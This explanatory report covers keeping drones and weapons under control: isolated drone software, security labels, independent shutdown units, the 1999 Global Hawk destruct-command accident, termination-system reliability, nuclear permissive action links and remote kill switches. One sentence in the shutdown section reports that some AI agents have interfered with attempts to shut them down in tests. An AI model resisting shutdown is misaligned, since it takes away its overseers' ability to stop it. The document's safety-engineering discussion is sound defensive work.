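The intruder could not send a steering command to the flight computer either. The camera's part of the software could send the rest of the drone only the outlines of objects the camera had detected. Commands had to come through a separate component that decrypted and checked them.

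The helicopter faced two attacks in flight on 9 February 2017. In one, a device plugged into a USB socket during maintenance injected a virus into the data recorder. The virus spread through the original software and folded the camera away, which ended the mission, but on the rebuilt helicopter it could not leave the data recorder's part of the software.

Isolation did not stop the other attack, which used a mode in which the helicopter circles the point its camera is aimed at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a false point, on a mountain outside the permitted area. The kernel delivered the false coordinates because the camera program was supposed to send coordinates. A geofence, which separately checked the helicopter's position and speed, made it hover before it crossed the boundary.

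Such a check has to act early. Suppose a helicopter is flying at 50 metres a second, needs one second to react and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 50 metres before it starts braking and 50² / (2 × 2) = 625 metres while it brakes, so the geofence has to trigger 675 metres before the boundary. False coordinates can still send the helicopter anywhere inside the boundary.

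### Rules that keep secrets

The HACMS design is an example of layered security. Multi-level security in the strict sense starts with labels. Each program and each piece of data gets a level, such as Unclassified or Secret. The Bell–LaPadula rules, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed to formalise US military policy, contain two prohibitions:

- No reading up: a program may not read data above its own level.
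- No writing down: a program may not write data to a level below its own.

The ban on writing down protects against malicious software as well as careless people. If an intruder takes over a Secret program that is allowed to read a list of targets, the ban prevents the program from copying the list onto an unclassified video link.

Neither rule stops a program from writing *up*. Suppose an armed drone has an Unclassified camera program and Secret programs for navigation, weapon release and shutdown. The rules would keep the target list secret, but they would still let an intruder in the camera program launch a missile by sending the weapon program an order to fire.

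The rules can also hinder supervision. A soldier with an Unclassified radio could send a stop command to the Secret shutdown program, but a reply confirming that the drone has stopped would count as writing down to a lower classification level. The soldier would not receive it unless the designers made an exception.

### Rules that protect commands

Commands need integrity protection, which prevents unauthorized changes. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity by reversing the rules used to protect secrecy. It ranks programs by how far they can be trusted, and a program may not write to a more trusted program or read data from a less trusted one.

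In the example, the camera program would get the lowest level, with navigation, weapon release and shutdown above it in that order. The shutdown program could then send orders to all the others, and none of them could send it anything. So an intruder in the camera program could not order a shot or cancel a shutdown.

These rules are too strict for a working drone, because navigation could not use the camera either, so the drone could not follow a truck. The usual remedy is a guarded gateway, a small trusted program that is the only connection between two parts of the software. It checks every message and passes on only those that meet fixed conditions. David Clark and David Wilson set out a similar principle in 1987, that data may change only through approved procedures.

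The table shows how far an intruder in the camera program would get. In the last column, a gateway connects the camera to navigation, and the camera has no connection to weapon release or shutdown.

| What the intruder sends | Secrecy rules alone | Secrecy and integrity rules | The same rules with a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| False video to the operator | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
| False coordinates to navigation | Arrive | Blocked, as are genuine ones | Arrive if they pass the checks |
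| An order to release the weapon | Arrives | Blocked | Blocked |
| An order to cancel a shutdown | Arrives | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose the camera program reports each object as a box in a picture of 640 by 480 pixels. The gateway might accept a box only if it lies within the picture, has moved no more than 50 pixels since the last report, and reports arrive no more than 10 times a second. These checks stop impossible values and floods of messages but cannot establish whether the box contains a truck or a bus.

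False video is a serious danger for an armed drone. In the attack on the unprotected quadcopter, the attackers sent the operator a picture of a skull, which was easy to notice. A more careful intruder could show an old recording of an empty road, and the operator might approve a shot that kills people. No rule inside the drone can prevent this if the operator has no other source of information. A second sensor with different software would help.

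The helicopter had several gateways. One checked that commands came from an authenticated ground station, and another checked what that station was allowed to do. Under the NATO protocol that the helicopter uses, one station may have permission to steer the camera while another flies the aircraft. But in the mode where the helicopter follows its camera, whoever steers the camera also steers the helicopter. Designers therefore have to consider the indirect effects of each permission as well as the command it covers.

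### A shutdown path that does not depend on the control software

Because an intruder in a drone's control program can make it ignore genuine stop commands and expired permissions, the shutdown path has to work even when the software it is meant to stop is hostile. This leads to four requirements:

- The stop command must reach the shutdown unit without passing through the control program.
- The control program must have no means of changing the unit's memory, keys or clock.
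- It must also be unable to use up the processing time or battery power that the unit needs.
- The unit must cut the weapon's power itself instead of asking the control program to do so.

A kernel such as seL4 can enforce much of this on a shared computer. But the shutdown unit would still share a kernel, chip and power supply with the control program, so a separate chip with its own receiver and battery is safer for a weapon. In tests, some AI agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so designers may have to guard against interference from the control program even when no outsider has broken in.

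The HACMS aircraft met these requirements to different degrees. The quadcopter's operator could restart the camera's part of the software because the restart command did not pass through that part. The quadcopter also had a separate hobby radio connected directly to the flight computer. The radio would have worked after an attack on the mission computer, but not if an intruder had taken over the flight computer.

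The helicopter had the most independent override, a safety pilot on board who could disable its automatic system. DARPA writes that its team was so confident in the software that it risked the lives of two pilots, while Rockwell Collins mentions only one. DARPA's account leaves out the pilot's ability to override the system, which, according to Rockwell Collins, kept the flight safe regardless of changes to the mission software. The flight therefore showed that the software resisted two attacks, but the safety of those on board did not depend on it alone.

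### What the proof leaves out

The helicopter's mission computer used an Intel chip, and the proof for the Intel version of seL4 still had gaps when Rockwell Collins published its report. According to the seL4 project's list of caveats, a later version closed these gaps only for a kernel without the chip's virtualisation functions, and it did not include the security proofs. The helicopter used these functions to run Linux in a separate compartment, and developers have since found defects in this unverified part of the kernel. The flight computer also ran a commercial operating system without a formal proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

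Hardware can break the guarantees of a finished proof. Some devices, such as fast network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's address tables. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof assumes such devices are absent or behave correctly. Many chips have a second set of tables to restrict these devices, but in May 2026 no verified version of the kernel accounted for them, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*. A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory can also invalidate the proof's predictions.

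A specification can also be wrong. The helicopter's geofence was a rectangle on the map with no height limit, so it could work as specified while the helicopter flew into the ground inside the rectangle. If someone enters the wrong corner points, the software will reliably enforce the wrong boundary.

Unverified drivers, the small programs that operate individual devices, caused more trouble during HACMS than anything else. One driver's clock ran a third slower than real time. If a drone used that clock for a 60-second permission to fire, the permission would last about 90 seconds. The kernel could keep intruders away from the clock but would not correct its speed.

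Cofer and colleagues concede that there is no straightforward defence against someone who takes over an authorised user's identity. They assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because designers should not decide in advance what a legitimate military user may need to do. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a related criticism of the quadcopter's autopilot, which rejected malformed messages but remained vulnerable to harmful ones in the correct format.

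Limits that apply to every user can reduce this danger. In the February 2017 flight plan, the helicopter was to reject a route outside the geofence even though the route came from its own operator. It would also reject such a route from a thief using the operator's credentials, unless those credentials allowed the thief to move the geofence. For a weapon, the designers could require a second person's approval, so that one stolen identity would not be enough to use it.

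The engineers also proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every valid command that reached it. Since jamming can keep commands from arriving, they required the aircraft to carry out its lost-link procedure when the link fails.

### Machines that write proofs

A proof applies to one version of the software. When programmers change the kernel, they have to rerun the proof and repair any steps that fail. There are 48 lines of proof for every line of code, so even small updates can be expensive. Cost is probably one reason the methods have spread slowly. The quadcopter's autopilot never came into wide use, although DARPA has since applied tools from the programme to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

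AI is now reducing the work that formal proofs require. *PROMISE* (2026) tests an AI system on 223 theorems from the seL4 project, whose proofs have to stay valid as the code around them changes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines an AI model with a program that checks proofs. The model proposes a step, the checker carries it out, and other tools discard steps that lead to a contradiction or repeat earlier work. In the paper's example, two models failed to prove a theorem about seL4 without this help. Models have become much better at formal proof since the paper appeared in March.

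If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a proof like seL4's, the human effort would fall from 11 person-years to about one. Proofs are an unusually safe task to give to AI because the checker rejects any proof with a false step, so nobody has to trust the AI system.

The checker does not protect against a bad specification. Suppose an AI system tidies up a lost-link procedure and changes the wait before the drone turns home from 10 seconds to 100. If the specification requires only that the drone eventually turn home, the new version passes. At 30 metres a second, the drone would fly 3 km instead of 300 metres before turning. A human reviewer who knows why the wait was 10 seconds would probably catch the mistake, but only if someone shows them the change.

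### Who approves a change

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires such a review. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Programmers must treat code from AI as unverified input and remain fully accountable for it. They must also record which AI models they used, MeriTalk reports.

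The rule is sensible, but its value depends on what counts as critical. For a military robot, the critical parts should include the lost-link procedure, the shutdown unit, the gateways and the settings that determine which programs may communicate. The settings are easy to overlook because they may not look like program code. One added line could connect the camera program directly to weapon release, and the kernel would enforce the new setting just as it enforced the old one.

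Reviewers also need to check the assembled software, since correct parts can fail when combined. During HACMS, two automatic tools allowed different amounts of space for the same piece of data, one 300 bytes and the other 67. When the program cleared the data, it erased more than 200 bytes of neighbouring memory and crashed. Either tool's output could have looked correct to a reviewer who checked only that output.

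The person who approves a change should not be the one who wrote it or asked the AI for it. The robot should install only the version that the reviewer approved, which requires updates signed with a key that the programmers do not hold. If a security hole needs closing urgently, an army could switch off the affected function until a reviewer is available instead of skipping the review, provided the robot can operate without that function.

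Isolation makes this amount of review practical. Suppose a robot has 100,000 lines of software and a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, so reading everything would take 500 hours. If the kernel confines the camera and other less critical programs so that only 5,000 lines can affect the weapon or its shutdown, reading those lines would take 25 hours. Programmers can then update the camera software every week with a lighter check, as long as they do not change its connections to the rest of the robot.

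## The Global Hawk of 1999: a destruct command meant for another aircraft

On 29 March 1999 a US Air Force Global Hawk crashed in the California desert because it carried out a valid command to end its flight. Staff at another Air Force range had sent the command as a test, not knowing that the aircraft was in the air. Nobody had broken into its software, so the isolation that protected DARPA's helicopter would not have helped. The aircraft, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of 35 metres, cost about $45 million with its sensors.

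Test ranges often require a termination system on drones and missiles that could otherwise fly into a populated area. ACC News Service's *Officials release QF-4 drone accident report* describes a typical use. A QF-4, a fighter jet converted into a target drone, stalled and went out of control, and its ground controller destroyed it by radio. Nobody was hurt.

### The programmed dive

The command reached the Global Hawk about 20 minutes after it left Edwards Air Force Base, according to Baker (1999), *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) over the naval range at China Lake, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. Thompson reported in Time that it shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive. It rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour beside its F-16 escort. At that speed it would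 have hit the ground in little more than a minute.

The drone had expelled its fuel from the wingtips and did not burn, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999). It came down inside a restricted area and injured no one. The termination system therefore worked well, but there had been no reason to use it. The crash also destroyed the programme's only complete set of sensors, which Drezner and Leonard (2002), in *Innovative Development*, consider a worse loss than the money.

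### Who sent the command

The accident board found that the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff were preparing for the Global Hawk's first military exercise, according to Drezner and Leonard's summary. Nellis was testing the Global Hawk's own termination code, which explains why the aircraft accepted the command. In October 1999, however, Norris reported in the magazine Flight International that the manufacturer blamed a test signal meant for "another remotely operated vehicle" more than 250 km away.

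The distances are easier to reconcile, since Thompson put the second team "more than 100 miles away" and 250 km is about 155 miles.

It is less clear why the aircraft picked up the signal from Nellis and not the one from Edwards. According to the Associated Press's *Test signal caused crash of spy aircraft* (1999), an Air Force lawyer said the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the Edwards signal and received the next strongest one. Another newspaper's version of the same report attributes this explanation to the accident board. Norris wrote that a banked turn had briefly cut off a signal that kept the termination system from activating. After the investigation, Flight International reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards had been on.

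Height alone is unlikely to explain the missing signal from Edwards, because an aircraft at 41,000 feet and about 75 km away has a clear line of sight to the base. If both ranges had transmitted with equal power, the signal from Edwards would have been about 11 times as strong as the other range's, or (250 / 75)². A turn could have briefly shielded the antenna, but a simpler explanation is that the transmitter at Edwards was switched off.

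### How far a command carries

These signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curvature of the Earth limits their range. Over flat ground, an aircraft at a height of *h* metres can receive signals from a ground transmitter up to about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres away. At 300 metres the limit is 71 km, and at 12,500 metres it is 460 km. The Nellis signal could have reached the Global Hawk only if the aircraft was above about 3,700 metres, or somewhat higher if mountains stood in the way.

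Air Force rules did not take this into account. According to Flight International, they required staff to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas. Ranges also routinely share frequencies. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the current US rulebook for such systems, lists three in common use at all ranges.

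The receiver could not make up for this, because the system identified commands by tones, which are audio pitches carried on the radio signal. In the standard's sequence, tones A and C together arm the system. The sender then replaces C with B to end the flight, and the receiver ignores this second step unless the first came before it. An example in the standard gives five vehicles the same pair of tones for termination but different pairs for arming. Such a code can distinguish vehicles, but it does not identify the sender. According to NASA, the Global Hawk received both the arm and the destruct command from the wrong range, so the two-step sequence gave no protection.

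Office procedures failed too. The contractor, Ryan, had broken off a flight on Friday and decided to repeat it on Monday. Drezner and Leonard write that the accident report faulted Ryan for not following the notification procedures. Other participants said that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but that the person who usually coordinated frequencies was on leave that day. The Air Force lawyer said no one was to blame, but the procedures were inadequate if one person's absence could make them fail.

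| What went wrong | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Nellis staff did not know about the Monday flight | Confirmation from every range within radio reach before anyone transmits a termination code |
| The ranges did not coordinate frequencies | Coordination based on the aircraft's altitude |
| Nellis sent the complete sequence over the air | A test through a cable |
| Edwards' signal did not drown out the one from Nellis | A continuous signal from the responsible range |
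| The receiver accepted another range's command | A key that only the responsible range holds that day |
| The dive began at once and nobody could cancel it | A short delay in which the operators can object |

The cable test is the cheapest of these measures, but a range also has to test its antenna at some point. A continuous signal would probably also have worked. The standard now requires receivers to reject an interfering signal with less than 80% of the intended signal's power. If both transmitters had equal power, the signal from Nellis would have reached the aircraft with about 9% of the intended signal's power.

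The delay is harder to justify. Drezner and Leonard note that no human could disregard the command, as a pilot on board could have done. But at 400 miles an hour, a 10-second delay lets an aircraft that may be heading for a town fly another 1.8 km. The standard also requires termination to be irrevocable once it starts.

### A ground fault and a headset cord

Lockheed Martin lost its Polecat, an experimental drone with a 27-metre wingspan, on 18 December 2006. A failure in the ground equipment for flight termination activated the aircraft's automatic fail-safe, which ended the flight. The public explanation does not specify which part failed. If the equipment stopped transmitting, the aircraft could not distinguish a broken transmitter from a real emergency. An expiring permission to fire has the same weakness, but a false expiry only interrupts an attack.

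In the third case, a headset cord started a Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown aboard the frigate Halyburton. The cord pressed the space bar, which had started to work like the enter key, according to a Pentagon report quoted by UAS Vision. Fox News reported that completing the self-destruct takes several more steps and that the helicopter survived.

| Aircraft | Source of the error | Would encryption have helped? | A better safeguard |
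|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | Wrong sender | Only if Nellis did not have the key | A separate key for each range and day |
| Polecat | Faulty ground equipment | No | A second transmitter with its own power supply |
| Fire Scout | Operator's slip, made worse by a software fault | No, because the input came from the right station | A covered switch away from the keyboard, and a second person to confirm |

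The extra steps saved the Fire Scout because a cord is unlikely to complete all of them by chance, but they did not protect the Global Hawk from the staff at Nellis, who completed the whole sequence on purpose.

### Encrypted commands

The Global Hawk crash led the Air Force to look into encrypting destruct commands, according to *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011). A second accident, in November 2001, added to the pressure. An unintended destruct action ended an Army missile's flight after about 55 seconds, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001).

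Tow describes the older tone systems as "secure but not encrypted", which overstates their security, since anyone who recorded a fixed sequence of tones could send it again. The Enhanced Flight Termination System replaced the tones with digital messages encrypted with Triple DES, a standard cipher of the time, and added error correction to protect them from interference. A working group began studying the options in April 2000. The first flight with production equipment took place in July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash.

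Encryption might not have saved the Global Hawk. Nellis was preparing to control flights the following month, so it would have needed a valid key. If the Air Force had used one key for all Global Hawks, the test command would have passed every check. To prevent this, the key has to be specific to one aircraft and one flight, or at least to one range and one day.

The new system still requires an arm command before a terminate command. Unlike encryption, this step protects against some operator slips and equipment faults.

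### Ending a flight by preset rules

Some newer systems can end a flight without a command. An onboard computer compares the vehicle's position and speed with preset limits and ends the flight if the vehicle goes outside them, flies erratically or starts to break up. If the Global Hawk had carried only such a system, the test at Nellis would not have ended its flight, because the aircraft was flying normally and inside its permitted area.

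Under the standard, the computer needs at least two independent sources of position data, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds. At 400 miles an hour, the Global Hawk travels about 540 metres in that time. An onboard system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

The main weakness of this design is that someone must foresee every situation in which the flight should end. A range officer with a radio can react to something the rules do not cover, such as a fishing boat straying into the area. Someone may also enter the wrong boundary, as with the geofence on DARPA's helicopter, and the computer would then destroy a healthy aircraft.

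### What 99.9% reliability means

The Range Commanders Council requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, which means strong evidence that the system will fail in no more than one termination in 1,000. As with the self-deactivating mines, showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

Nobody is likely to run that many complete trials. The standard instead accepts compliance with its design rules, tests of every component and a check of the whole system before flight. This is a reasonable substitute, but the reliability figure then depends on whether the component tests cover what happens in real flights. By 2011 the encrypted system had completed about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure, according to Tow. Those operations alone support a reliability of only about 96% at the same confidence level.

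The standard also forbids any single failure that could keep the system from working. It allows single failures that could end a flight by mistake, provided the owner shows that they would not create an unacceptable safety risk and formally accepts the risk to the mission. This is sensible for an uncrewed aircraft over an empty range, because failing to end a flight may kill people, which is worse than the financial cost of ending one by mistake. The rule does not work with people on board, and NASA (2023) warns that units developed for uncrewed rockets lack the controls a crew needs against accidental activation.

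### One receiver, two or three

Adding receivers can reduce missed terminations or mistaken ones, depending on how many must agree. Suppose each receiver misses a real command 1% of the time and produces a false one on 0.1% of flights, independently of the others. If two receivers must agree, a miss by either one blocks a real command, so the chance of a missed termination is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. A false termination requires both receivers to produce a false command on the same flight, and the chance of that is 0.001², or one in a million.

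When any two of three receivers must agree, a miss requires at least two failures. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The table applies these rules to 10,000 flights, of which 100 need to end early.

| Rule | Missed terminations | Aircraft destroyed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 | 10 |
| Either of two | 0.01 | 20 |
| Both of two | 2 | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 0.03 | 0.03 |

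A single receiver destroys ten aircraft by mistake, a loss of $450 million at $45 million each. A third receiver costs far less, but it adds weight and needs its own battery and wiring. The circuit that counts the votes also needs a back-up, because one fault there would disable all three receivers. Of the four arrangements, only "either of two" and "two of three" miss fewer than one termination in 1,000.

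The standard lets designers use different rules for a command and for a lost signal. Either of two receivers can end the flight when it gets a valid command. But designers can connect the receivers so that, once the fail-safe is active on both, neither ends the flight over a lost signal until the other has also lost the signal or its power. This prevents a single broken receiver from destroying the aircraft. A broken ground transmitter can still destroy it, because both receivers then lose the signal.

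Voting would not have saved the Global Hawk either, since three identical receivers would all have accepted the command from Nellis, a common-cause failure. If one false command in ten reaches all three receivers, a two-of-three rule would still lose about one aircraft per 10,000 flights, compared with 0.03 if false commands reached each receiver independently. It would help more to require two different kinds of evidence, such as a radio command and an onboard finding that the aircraft has left its route. But if the navigation system failed and reported a normal flight, this requirement would block a termination that the range officer can see is necessary.

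### From the test range to the battlefield

Range rules are written for flights over empty ground. The standard requires a drone without an autopilot to fall within an evacuated area when it loses its control link. In a war, the drone may be over a town or its own troops, and an enemy could bring down a whole fleet of such drones by jamming their control links.

Ranges can also coordinate their frequencies, as Edwards and Nellis should have done, but an enemy will not cooperate. If a drone is 200 km from its own station and 20 km from an enemy transmitter of equal power, the enemy's signal is 100 times as strong at the drone. That is enough to block a destruct command, even if encryption prevents the enemy from forging one. The continuous signal that would probably have protected the Global Hawk would also help an enemy locate the station sending it.

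The people who make the decision would also have a harder job. On a range, safety staff control the termination console, track the aircraft closely and have no other task. The system that NASA and the Air Force were building at Edwards in 2011 could handle two missions at once, with five vehicles in each. An officer responsible for 200 attack drones could not watch each one as closely and would probably have to rely on preset rules or on alarms from the drones.

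Even a justified termination can do harm in combat, because the wreck may leave explosives on the ground and give the enemy usable parts. The Global Hawk's practice of erasing its secret data before termination is worth copying. A command that only disarms the weapon is often better, because operators who still have a link can reverse it if it was sent by mistake.

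## Nuclear weapon locks and the proposal for remote kill switches in other arms

Unlike the Global Hawk, which flew normally until a command ended its flight, a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link (PAL) stays unusable until someone enters a code. The PAL is a lock in or on the weapon that prevents people from arming or launching it without that code. American engineers built the first PALs in the early 1960s, mainly for weapons in Europe. In 2014 a Harvard professor proposed a similar lock for tanks and missiles.

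### A sentry with a gun

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accompanied a US congressional committee to bases in Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons for its NATO allies. At one base he saw American nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers guarded by a young American soldier, according to Burr (2014). Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

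Officially, the United States controlled these weapons, but the pilots could have flown away with them. President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangement "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive.

The lock came out of a safety project at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Engineers there had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts that Agnew had heard about the switch at a routine briefing and realised after the trip that it could also control who used a weapon. Sandia called the lock a "Prescribed Action Link", but the armed services insisted on "Permissive", which sounded less like an order from civilians.

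Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American troops, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, lists four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
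3. Prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make the weapons useless to anyone who seizes them.

Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against the first danger and to deter the third. The fourth aim required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and no such weapon existed yet.

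### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, calls this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict because every lock that prevents misuse can also jam, lose power or reject the code when a tired officer mistypes it. The US military chiefs at first used this argument against the locks.

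Extra weapons make it easier to ensure that one will work when authorized, because a second can replace a weapon whose lock wrongly rejects a correct code. They also make it harder to ensure that none is ever misused. If each weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of misuse in a year, a stockpile of 1,000 has about a one-in-1,000 chance of at least one misuse that year. An army with thousands of armed drones has the same problem, so each drone needs a stricter lock than it would if it were the only one.

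Under the handbook, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a serious accident. The handbook gives no numerical limit for deliberate misuse. Engineers can test how a lock behaves in a fire, but a thief will look for weaknesses that the tests did not cover.

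In practice the United States often put being able to launch its nuclear weapons ahead of preventing their unauthorised use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977 and that presidents had delegated much of their launch authority in advance.

### Possession without authority

The locks let the United States station a weapon with people who had no power to use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes how this worked in NATO. An allied unit had the aircraft and an American unit guarded the bomb. NATO commanders sent the allied unit the mission order, and American commanders sent the guards the authority to transfer and release the bomb. The guards handed it over only after a valid order had arrived by each route.

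How tightly a PAL controls a weapon depends on who holds the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, even the American officer guarding the weapon, though giving it to that officer would restore the readiness of 1962 and most of its risks. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters gives more protection but requires a working communications link.

Later PALs also limit the number of attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so ten guesses would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. After too many wrong codes, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory. This lockout works for a weapon in a guarded bunker, but it would be a mistake on a robot that accepts codes by radio, because a stranger could disable the robot by sending wrong codes. Long digital signatures make guessing hopeless even if the robot doesn't limit attempts.

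The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to the weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is less reliable than two independent checks, because crew members know each other and one may persuade or threaten the other. Blair pointed out that two Minuteman crew members could once have composed a valid launch order for the entire missile force. American missile crews now need a code from outside, so two members who agree to misuse their missiles cannot launch them without it.

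Sandia kept the locks separate from the devices that prevent accidents. According to Stevens, the lock should open soon after authorisation so that troops are ready, while the safety switch should close as late as possible. The Air Force's ageing F-4 fighters could not send the safety signal to one type of bomb in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the safety switch on the ground, so these bombs stood on alert with only one of their two safety features. A robot that has permission to fire should keep its weapon's safety catch on until just before the shot.

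### When no message arrives

Jamming a stop command lets the weapon carry on, but jamming an unlock code keeps it locked.

| Control | If jamming blocks the message | If someone steals the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The weapon continues | The thief can stop the weapon |
| Coded lock | A locked weapon stays locked and an open one stays open | A thief who also has the weapon can open it |
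| Expiring permission | The weapon stops when the permission runs out | The thief can extend the permission |
| Crew procedure | The crew follows its standing orders | There is no code to steal, but someone could deceive or coerce the crew |

A lock protects a weapon only until someone opens it. After that, locking it again requires a stop command, which a robot that has lost contact cannot receive. A robot therefore needs a lock that closes by itself, such as a permission that expires.

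### British submarines

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and relies on the crews to control them. Its Trident missiles have no coded locks (PALs), according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) says that commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. Asked in 1995 whether its missiles would have such locks, the government declined to give details (Hansard, 1995). Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007) says that until 1998 a crew could arm one of Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs with a bicycle lock key.

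The safeguard requires several people to cooperate and lets them watch one another. In a launch drill that Acton (2008) describes, the submarine's executive officer carries the printed message to the control room while a second officer walks behind to check that nobody swaps it.

American submarine crews need a code from outside to launch, so code locks are possible on submarines. But Britain has only four missile submarines and no other nuclear weapons. If an attack killed everyone who held the code, a lock would leave the submarine on patrol unable to fire its missiles, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to attack the government first. Gower writes in *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications* that the system for carrying the prime minister's decision has several paths and fall-backs but might not survive such an attack.

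For that case, each prime minister writes letters by hand to the submarine commanders. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. No prime minister has published the contents. The prime minister need not order retaliation. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him.

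A submarine commander first has to conclude that the government is gone, and must do so without transmitting because a signal could reveal the vessel's position. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reports that one of the last tests is whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme has been off the air for several days.

In this arrangement, losing contact can lead to an attack, whereas a permission that expires ends an attack when contact is lost. The crew has days to decide and can consider whether its own antenna is broken, but a robot has no crew to make that judgment. A "sealed letter" in its memory would be a rule that lets it attack after losing contact, and jamming could trigger that rule. The British method is therefore a poor model for uncrewed weapons.

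### The captured tanks of Mosul

In June 2014 the armed group ISIS took the Iraqi city of Mosul and captured American equipment, including tanks and helicopters, meant for three Iraqi army divisions. ISIS then used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, proposed in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that owners be able to disable such weapons remotely, as they can a stolen iPhone.

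In the simplest version of Zittrain's proposal, a tank stops working after a set date unless it has received a signed renewal by satellite. In a note in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, Zittrain suggests renewing about every six months and letting crews enter the code by hand. Zittrain told Johnson and Alluri (2015), in *Should weapons have a kill switch?*, that "kill switch" had been the wrong name. The weapon would shut down without a renewal, with no need for a shutdown order, and buyers would know about the mechanism.

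A six-month renewal period would have been too long at Mosul, where ISIS captured the dam about two months after the city. If the tanks' expiry dates had been spread evenly over six months, only a third of the tanks would have stopped working by then. With monthly renewals, all of them would have stopped.

Another version, which Zittrain credits to a foreign policy analyst, would use GPS to prevent anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels from working outside Syria. A reader of Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) pointed out that if the missile needs a GPS signal to fire, a cheap jammer can stop the rebels from using it, but if it can fire without a signal, a thief can use the same jammer to unlock it anywhere.

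A remote kill switch also needs someone to control it. Zittrain's easiest case is control by the country that receives the weapons, which would have let Iraq disable the tanks it lost. The supplier could control the switch instead, which would turn weapons into a service. The UN Security Council could also control it, but any permanent member could then veto its use, so it could probably be used only against groups that all five permanent members oppose.

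### Hackers, thieves and suspicious buyers

Most critics worry that an enemy will find a way to turn the weapons off. Gizmodo liked the idea of kill switches but thought it impractical, since armed forces distrust anything hackable. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain said that expiry dates largely solve this problem, because a hacker could at most keep a weapon working past its date. He is right about a hacker who breaks into the tank's receiver and can only forge renewals. But an enemy could still stop the tanks by blocking genuine renewals for long enough or disabling the office that sends them.

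The office's signing key is also worth stealing. If the tanks rely only on expiring permissions, a thief could use the key to keep captured ones running. If the designers add an immediate "off" command, a thief with the key for that command could halt a whole army in mid-battle. Leaving the command out is safer, but the owners then have to wait for a captured tank's permission to expire. Separate keys for each buyer or brigade would limit the damage from a stolen key, as they do when a robot is captured.

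Anyone who has the weapon can try to remove the lock. Designers of nuclear weapons can bury a PAL inside a complicated device that few people understand. A robot's machine gun is easier to unbolt and fire by hand, so a lock on the robot can stop it from aiming and firing by itself but can't stop someone from using the gun. Zittrain accepts that no lock is foolproof and wants to judge locks by the time and effort needed to break them. A lock that takes three months to remove is useful against a group that needs its captured weapons next week.

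Soldiers fear a weapon that will not fire when they need it. If 1,000 tanks each needed a monthly renewal and one attempt in 100 failed, ten tanks would stop every month. Crews who started trying ten days early would avoid nearly all of these failures, but that wouldn't help a garrison that had been under siege and out of contact for six weeks. Crews with another radio could enter a code read out over it. Remote kill switches are hardly worth the trouble for rifles, and Zittrain would limit them to heavier weapons.

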